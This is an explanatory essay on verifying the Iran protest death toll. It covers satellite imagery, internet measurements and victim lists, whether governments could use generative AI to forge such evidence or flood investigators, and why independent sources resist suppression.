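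Official material can also reveal what a government is hiding. The Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh used a state television report and documents visible in it to establish that at least 950 bodies had reached one Tehran morgue in two days.

The death toll is still disputed. Zeteo's *Where Did the 40,000 Iran Protests Death Toll Number Come From?* argues that estimates of 30,000 to 40,000 remain unproven and drew attention away from more careful counts. Columbia University researcher Les Roberts thought even 30,000 was almost certainly too low. He and Paul Spiegel of Johns Hopkins University agreed that settling the question would require open access to hospital, civil registry and burial records, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran normally records very roughly 35,000 deaths a month, so even an honestly reported monthly total should show whether there were closer to 7,000 or 30,000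 extra deaths.

### Can generative AI fake these traces?

Generative AI is a much greater threat to images, testimony and documents than to measurements. Generating text and pictures doesn't change how much light a satellite detects or how many Iranian computers answer a message.

A model can produce a satellite image of an undamaged school, or of graves that don't exist, but the forgery has to agree with what other satellites recorded before and afterwards. When Iran released satellite images of damage to American bases, Washington Post reporters overlaid them with older Planet images and blurrier ones from Copernicus, and concluded that they seemed genuine. The Iranian images and the reporters' own search of the Planet images revealed damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites. Withholding real images helps forgers by making such comparisons less conclusive. One of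 the reporters, Evan Hill, told CJR that recent Planet images would have let the team be fully confident.

Fabricated witnesses may be a bigger problem for victim lists. A government could report an invented death to a human rights group, with generated photographs and a fake cousin who answers questions by text, then show the supposed victim alive on television. One such mistake could discredit thousands of accurate entries. Iran Human Rights counts only deaths that it has verified directly or through two independent sources, but one model can write the messages of both sources. A group therefore needs at least one source whom it knew before the crisis or whom someone it trusts has met in person.

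False reports can also delay the count even if none of them get onto the list. HRANA had 11,744 cases to review. If each takes two hours, the review would take about 23,500 hours, or a year for 12 people. Another 50,000 generated reports would make the queue more than five times as long. Flooding investigators instead of readers therefore suits a government that only needs a delay.

Governments could generate official records as well. Soviet leaders had the officials who ran the 1937 census executed after its results displeased them. With a language model, the leaders could have produced millions of consistent census forms without relying on officials who might object. The forms would still have to agree with records outside the census, such as food sales and school enrollment. The more of these records a government has to falsify, the more people learn that something is wrong.

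### Searching what nobody has time to read

AI can also help investigators. A language model could search the more than 143,330 reports behind HRANA's record for every account of bodies arriving at a particular hospital. Software that compares satellite images could search the 250,000 that Planet reopened for places where a building had disappeared or someone had dug up a field.

Investigators still need to check the software's matches. Comparing HRANA's 4,555 published names with the government's 3,038 involves about 13.8 million pairs, so a program that wrongly matched only 1 pair in 100,000 would produce about 138 false matches. The two lists also add different details to the names. HRANA gives ages and places where it can, while the government gives fathers' names and parts of national identity numbers. Many matches would therefore rest on the name alone, and investigators would have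 to confirm them with someone who knew the victim.

### Why three sources are harder to fake than one

Suppose soldiers have killed protesters in a town and the government wants outsiders to think the town is calm. It has to keep them from detecting the crisis through any of three sources: satellite images, internet measurements and a list of victims. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of succeeding with each. If the sources are independent, meaning that success with one doesn't change its chance with another, its chance of succeeding with all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.

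Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the sources share a weakness the government can exploit, for instance because all three reach the public through one organisation that it has infiltrated. If they do, the government defeats all three. Otherwise, it has a 12.5 percent chance of defeating each one, independently of the others. Its chance of defeating any one source is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30 percent. But its chance of defeating all three is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 percent, more than seven times as high as before.

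The number of sources can therefore be misleading. Koettl reports that five American satellite companies cut off high-resolution images of Iran and its neighbours, so having five suppliers gave journalists little protection against losing access. Two victim lists that rely on the same witness are barely better than one, and a newspaper, a broadcaster and a chatbot that all repeat one estimate count as a single source.

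Evidence of a crisis is hardest to suppress when no single party can suppress all of its sources. The Iranian government can threaten the family of a dead protester in Shiraz, but it can't order a European satellite operator not to photograph the cemetery. Parents in Minab can still name their children who were killed at school, even if the US government asks the satellite company Planet to withhold a picture of the bombed building.
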